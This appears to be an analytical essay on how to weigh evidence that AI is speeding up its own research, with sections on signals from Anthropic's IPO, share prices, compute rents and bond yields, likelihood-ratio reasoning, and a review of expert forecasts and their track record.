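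This is good evidence that AI had not transformed most businesses by the time of the survey. It is only weak evidence against RSI, because most of the three years came before the agents that changed work at Anthropic, and executives in other industries have no special knowledge of AI research. An AI company can also adopt a new model the day it finishes training, while a bank or hospital may need years to change its procedures.

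RSI could begin without much revenue, because the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities and customers may care more about broad ones. A company might also keep its best model for its own researchers. If it moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to running research agents, its revenue could fall while its research sped up.

Large revenue without RSI is at least as easy to imagine. If models stopped improving tomorrow, businesses would probably still spend years finding more uses for them, and AI companies could grow many times larger.

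### The Anthropic offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and three days later it published its report on recursive self-improvement. The timing, like METR's investigation, raises the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to impress investors. Nolan (2026) left the motive open at the time but noted that Anthropic wanted people outside AI companies to take part in the discussion.

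The prospectus followed on October 26. Mowshowitz interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement (RSI), and reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. The prospectus also lists RSI among the safety risks. Anthropic therefore presented the same possibility as a reason to buy the shares and as a reason to be careful. Neither presentation shows how likely RSI is. Companies list remote dangers as well as probable ones, and *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) shows how long such a list can be.

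The law makes a prospectus more reliable than a blog post in some respects. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to report its revenue and the share of its code written by AI accurately. Its prospectus still carries the standard notice on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

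Legal liability does much less to keep forecasts accurate. Courts are reluctant to punish a company for a wrong prediction if it believed the prediction and gave clear warnings. Investors also rarely sue because a company warned them of something that never happened. It was therefore legally safer for Anthropic to say in the prospectus that it might imminently meet its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration than to deny it. Vague terms are safe too, which may be why the company never defined a code "contribution".

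### What the share price can reveal

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50 and the price had fallen to about $95 by the afternoon. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97.

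A share can be valuable even if the company is unlikely to succeed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put Anthropic's target valuation at $1.4 trillion. Investors would pay that for a company certain to be worth $1.4 trillion, or for one with a 10% chance of being worth $14 trillion and otherwise worth nothing, so we can't infer the probability of success from the price.

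Shareholders might also gain little from RSI. A competitor could achieve it first, several companies could achieve it at about the same time and compete away the profits, or a government could take control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against its public mission, and its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. Outside shareholders could not force it to maximize its profit from a self-improving model.

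The price suggests that investors were not counting on explosive revenue growth. One more year of growth at the third-quarter rate would bring Anthropic's annual revenue to nearly $320 billion, more than a fifth of the $1.4 trillion valuation. If most investors had expected several years of such growth, at a good profit, the valuation would probably have been much higher.

Daily changes in the price are even less informative. The shares lost about 15% between the opening and mid-afternoon, but nobody had learned anything about AI research in those hours. An observer quoted by CBS News attributed the volatility to Anthropic's potential and "wildly different opinions" about its profits. Employees know more than the market, and *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. But people with most of their wealth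 in one company have good reason to sell some of their shares, whatever they know.

### Compute prices and interest rates

The price of compute reflects the technology more directly than a share price does. Todd argues that as AI improves, the rent for a chip should move toward the value of the work it can do. He put the rent of an H100, a common AI chip, at about $2 an hour and guessed that each chip could run ten AI workers. If each worker were worth a typical American office wage of about $50 an hour, the chip would produce $500 worth of work an hour. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Anthropic later reported that short-term compute cost it significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts.

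Rising chip rents could mean that AI labor is becoming much more valuable, or that demand for coding agents has temporarily outgrown the supply of chips. Only a long rise that continued as new data centers opened would favor the first explanation.

Interest rates may reveal what investors expect of AI in general. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save at all. In both cases lenders would demand higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). A standard formula in economics is

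real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, no risk of extinction and θ equal to one, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% implies 31%. Long-term real rates were below 2% when the three wrote. They reasoned that anyone who disagreed with the market could profit by borrowing or by betting against long-term bonds.

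The interest-rate argument works well against the view that explosive growth is almost certain, but poorly against the view that it is possible. Suppose a 30-year bond would normally yield 2% after inflation. Its repayment is worth almost nothing to people who have become extremely rich or have died. A 10% chance of such a future therefore lowers the bond's value by about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yield to only about 2.35%, a change that ordinary economic news can cause. A 50% chance would raise the yield to 4.3%, which would be hard to miss.

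Interest rates could also stay low for other reasons, even if some people expect an explosion. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. If the gains go mainly to the owners of AI companies, most savers have no reason to expect a richer future. Those who do expect an explosion may own too little to move a bond market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and they could lose money for years before turning out to be right. High rates wouldn't be clear evidence of such expectations either, because heavy borrowing to build data centers can raise rates even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy.

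Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, the releases were few and came before AI had much effect on AI research. Bond yields also reflect expected effects on the whole economy, so they would reveal little about an acceleration that stayed inside a few laboratories.

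## How to combine the signals, and what forecasters conclude

Code output, benchmark scores, job moves, revenue and bond yields all carry some information about RSI, but some carry much more than others. Anyone who wants a single overall estimate has to decide how far each signal should move it. Expressing these decisions as likelihood ratios makes it easier for other people to see where they disagree.

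### A worked example

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the chance that a famous researcher joins Anthropic is 60% if RSI is near and 50% if it is not. The ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the evidence doesn't favor either hypothesis.

The hypothesis in this example is the most demanding reading of "near": self-sustaining acceleration begins within two years, by December 2028.

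By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The table starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25 (20% divided by 80%), and uses likelihood ratios of 1.2 for talent moves, 1.3 for revenue and 3 for technical evidence. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Evidence taken into account | Combined ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
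| None | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Talent moves | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Revenue | 1.3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Talent moves and revenue | 1.56 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Technical evidence | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| All three | 4.68 | 1.17 | 54% |

Six independent signals as weak as the talent moves would together match the technical evidence, since 1.2^6 is about 3. People who agree about every piece of evidence can still reach different conclusions if they start from different probabilities. After applying all three ratios, someone who began at 5% would end at 20%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 82%.

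A ratio also depends on the hypothesis. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace doubled has a high ratio for the claim that AI already speeds up research, but a lower one for the claim that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In practice they often share a cause. Suppose a company releases a very strong model, and as a result customers spend more, researchers apply for jobs there, and the chief executive tells an interviewer that everything is about to change. Assume that such a release has a 60% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and 50% if it is false, that it always causes all three reactions, and that nothing else causes any of them.

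Each reaction then has a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying them gives 1.73, which raises a 20% probability to 30%. But anyone who has seen one of the reactions can already infer the other two, so the correct combined ratio is still 1.2 and the probability rises only to 23%.

News coverage makes it easy to mistake related signals for independent ones. An August Axios article combined remarks by four companies' leaders, the changes at Google, Lilian Weng's new job, two startups' funding and OpenAI's latest results in mathematics. A reader could count ten separate signs, but the people involved had seen many of the same results and were reacting to one another.

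Much of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, so the findings may not be independent. Suppose a reader assigns a likelihood ratio of 2 to each of four findings: the growth in code, the staff survey, the estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work, and the faster rise in benchmark scores. Multiplying them gives 16, which raises a 20% probability to 80%. If all four rose only because Anthropic gave its agents more compute, the combined ratio is closer to 2 and the probability is about 33%. The right answer is probably in between, since each finding measures something slightly different.

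Data from other sources would help more than a fifth figure from Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested public models and found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. METR's lower estimate for all developers suggests that Anthropic may not be typical.

Multiplying the ratios for separate findings can also understate their combined strength as evidence. For example, METR's conclusion that training compute had not grown faster would mean little on its own, but it rules out faster compute growth as the simplest alternative explanation for the steeper benchmark trend.

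### Tests for any signal

Few people will calculate a ratio for every news story. Five questions give a rough idea of how large it could be.

| Question | METR's estimate at Anthropic | A famous researcher's move | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is it to the feedback loop? | It measures the pace of progress directly | It reflects one person's opinion, at most | It pays for chips but mostly measures demand |
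| What else could explain it? | Reasoning training, hiring, more compute for experiments | Pay, access to chips, trouble with management | Wider adoption, prices, market share |
| Who gains if people believe it? | Anthropic, which decided what METR could publish | The recruit and the new employer | A company selling shares, though the law punishes false figures |
| Is it independent of the other signals? | Not of Anthropic's other data | Often not, since researchers follow one another | Partly, since it depends on the same model releases |
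| Would its absence have counted against RSI? | Yes | Hardly | A little |

People tend to forget the last question. If evidence is 60% likely when a hypothesis is true and 50% likely when it is false, its absence is 40% likely in the first case and 50% in the second, a ratio of 0.8. The absence should therefore lower a 20% probability to about 17%. Someone who took Andrej Karpathy's move to Anthropic as a sign of RSI should have become slightly more skeptical if he had stayed in education. Hardly anyone would have, which suggests that people should not have given the move much weight either.

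METR's estimate does better on this test. If the pace had been flat, skeptics would rightly have used it as evidence.

### What company leaders say

The leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and internal measurements, so their statements could be very informative, but two recent claims about the singularity are weak evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been making the same argument since January, according to Axios. Neither man offered a date or a measurement that could prove him wrong. Both might well have said the same if progress had been fast but not accelerating, so the likelihood ratio for such remarks is close to one.

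Leaders of AI companies have incentives both to exaggerate and to understate their progress, so we can't assume that they always exaggerate. A company about to sell shares benefits from seeming close to a breakthrough, while one that wants to avoid regulation or the duties in its own safety policy benefits from seeming further away. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts that in August, Anthropic stated more confidently in its public risk report than in the private version that AI had not doubled its pace.

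Dated forecasts are more useful because people can check them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher verdict. Four of the five forecasts it had settled by September were wrong, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site selects the most prominent predictions and grades each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that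 never does. Claude's share of code contributions at Anthropic passed 90% in September 2026, so Amodei's forecast was about a year late at his own company, though it was much further off for programmers in general.

Mowshowitz thinks outsiders paid too little attention to the companies. Anthropic had estimated its speedup at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report, so he was surprised that the report surprised so many people. He has a point about specific figures, since METR's work broadly supported Anthropic's estimate. That is a reason to give the company's next estimate more weight, though not to trust remarks about the singularity.

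### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts, who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records in general forecasting. For the main question, they estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

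An event like this would require progress at three times the old pace for two years. Those two years must end before 2029, so they must begin by the start of 2027. Twice the old pace would not be enough, but the answer could still be yes if progress sped up further and averaged three times the old pace over 2027 and 2028. Even that would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips.

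Respondents also estimated how specific discoveries would change their answers. If AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median would rise only from 20% to 20.5%, a ratio of 1.03. An expert consensus that AI could replace human researchers would move the experts above 50%.

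Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

The numbers are not very reliable, because the experts were not a representative sample, some participants seem to have understood the question differently, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

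In interviews from the same period, researchers gave reasons rather than probabilities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most interviewees at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas.

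The interviewees offered several explanations for this divide. Company researchers had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections proved false. Strong believers are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one feared seeming "a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject. Both groups' opinions therefore partly reflect where they work. Ten colleagues who agree after discussing a question together should not count as ten independent forecasters.

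The sample probably favors people who take the idea seriously. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Field and colleagues found seven of them through papers on the subject and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

The study's list of developments that would change participants' minds may be its most useful part, because they named these in advance. Some named AI that could complete a 40-hour task, and others named a tenfold uplift to researchers, the discovery of new algorithms, or success in mathematics competitions. The main list doesn't include revenue or job moves. AI has since gone well beyond competition mathematics. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift, but nobody has confirmed this. METR's tests became unreliable above 16 hours, before any model had clearly reached 40 hours.

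Seventeen participants also expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal or government use. If they are right, a lack of acceleration in public models or sales is weaker evidence against RSI than it seems.

### Forecasts from 2026

In *Import AI 455* (May 4, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He gave a 30% chance by 2027 and relied mainly on benchmark trends, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

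If the 30% refers to the end of 2027, Clark's forecast implies a risk of about 19% a year until then and 43% in 2028, so he expects the annual risk to rise quickly. He says he used publicly available information, so his job is a weaker reason to trust the forecast than it might seem, and outsiders can judge his argument.

Clark's 60% is the probability that AI will be able to build its successor by the end of 2028. Self-sustaining acceleration might not follow, because progress could still depend on a growing supply of chips. Someone who accepted his figure and gave even odds that such an AI would bring self-sustaining acceleration by the same date would arrive at 30%, plus any chance that the acceleration begins before full automation.

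The largest change of mind came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. On November 10, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The group defines this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

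They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
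| The group's full model, limited to simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They depend on METR's estimate, what staff say about their own productivity, or Anthropic's record of its own automation. If Anthropic is unusual, or its data are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

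The February date needs particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. The new calculation keeps only the simulations that match that speedup, although METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration, from all causes, was only 1.3.

Suppose someone believed the 4% estimate and thought METR had a 70% chance of reporting a doubled pace if AI's speedup really was 1.7 or more, and a 10% chance if it was not. The report would then be 7 times as likely with a speedup that large as without one, which would raise the 4% only to about 23%. To reach even odds, it would have to be 24 times as likely. The group's change of mind therefore makes sense only if the old model was also too confident. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and are looking for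 the reason, but have not reached a firm conclusion.

Cotra said that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She gave no probability for this, although people often treat it as a forecast. She also had not seen METR's unredacted report. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) takes her use of "naively" as an acknowledgment that the extrapolation is oversimplified.

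Next year's progress depends heavily on whether the pace keeps accelerating. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice its old level, the next year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubled every six months from there, the year would bring about 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubled every three months, about 10.8. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that better AI will speed researchers up more and more, though new ideas getting harder to find could cancel the gain.

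Others changed their minds in the same month. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected it by 2030. His main evidence included METR's report, so his revision and the AI Futures Project's rest partly on the same source. By November 19, the trade press was reporting that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive in 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

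On November 18, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the revisions were in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warned that people use "timelines" for many different events, from the automation of AI research to human extinction. Paul Christiano's warning of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, for example, concerns a later and more extreme event than the start of RSI.

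| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR, 8 experts | Two years with three times the earlier pace | Before 2029 | 20% |
| August 2025 | METR, 10 superforecasters | Same | Before 2029 | 8% |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI that could plausibly build its successor alone | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" |
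| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Under 50% |

No row asks about acceleration with fixed outside inputs, so none of these forecasts can replace the 20% in the worked example.

People who contribute to the same paper can disagree about dates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Clark as a contributor, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Jeff Clune, another contributor, gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance within two years. The list shows that prominent researchers in universities and companies take the possibility seriously, but not that they think it is near.

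### The track record

Early forecasters expected human-level AI much too soon. In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

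All three predictions are in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which leaves out forecasts that came true and so cannot show how often such forecasts fail. The predictions do show that leading experts can be confident and wrong by decades, which is a reason to start with a low prior. But these men had no measurements of machines doing AI research, so their mistakes are a weak argument against forecasts that rely on such measurements.

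More recent forecasts have usually predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

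One reader of the survey pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the new record meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was still wrong by years, but AI had improved less than the result suggests.

Forecasters who expected very fast progress have also made mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have taken METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. The horizon fell short of that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he estimated that progress had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate. His forecast for 2026 was too low, since METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic was well above his 1.15 to 1.3.

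*AI 2027* has a similarly mixed record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. By November, however, the group estimated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Both estimates could be right if AI began helping researchers before its effects reached released models. Alternatively, METR's estimate of AI's contribution may be too high.

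The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts toward earlier dates three times in 2026, most sharply in November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made a slight revision in August and added two inputs, revenue and the uplift to programmers, of which the group preferred uplift.

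A forecaster who expects to move an estimate to an earlier date should do so now, so revisions should go later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction could mean that the group had been reacting too slowly. But if each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the next revision will also be toward earlier dates.

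Forecasters who predict benchmark results well may not predict RSI well, because it has no past cases to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on existential risk in 2022, and many of its questions will not have answers until 2030. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute plans to use those questions to find out how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over longer periods. Under several of the 2026 forecasts, superhuman AI researchers would exist before those results are available.
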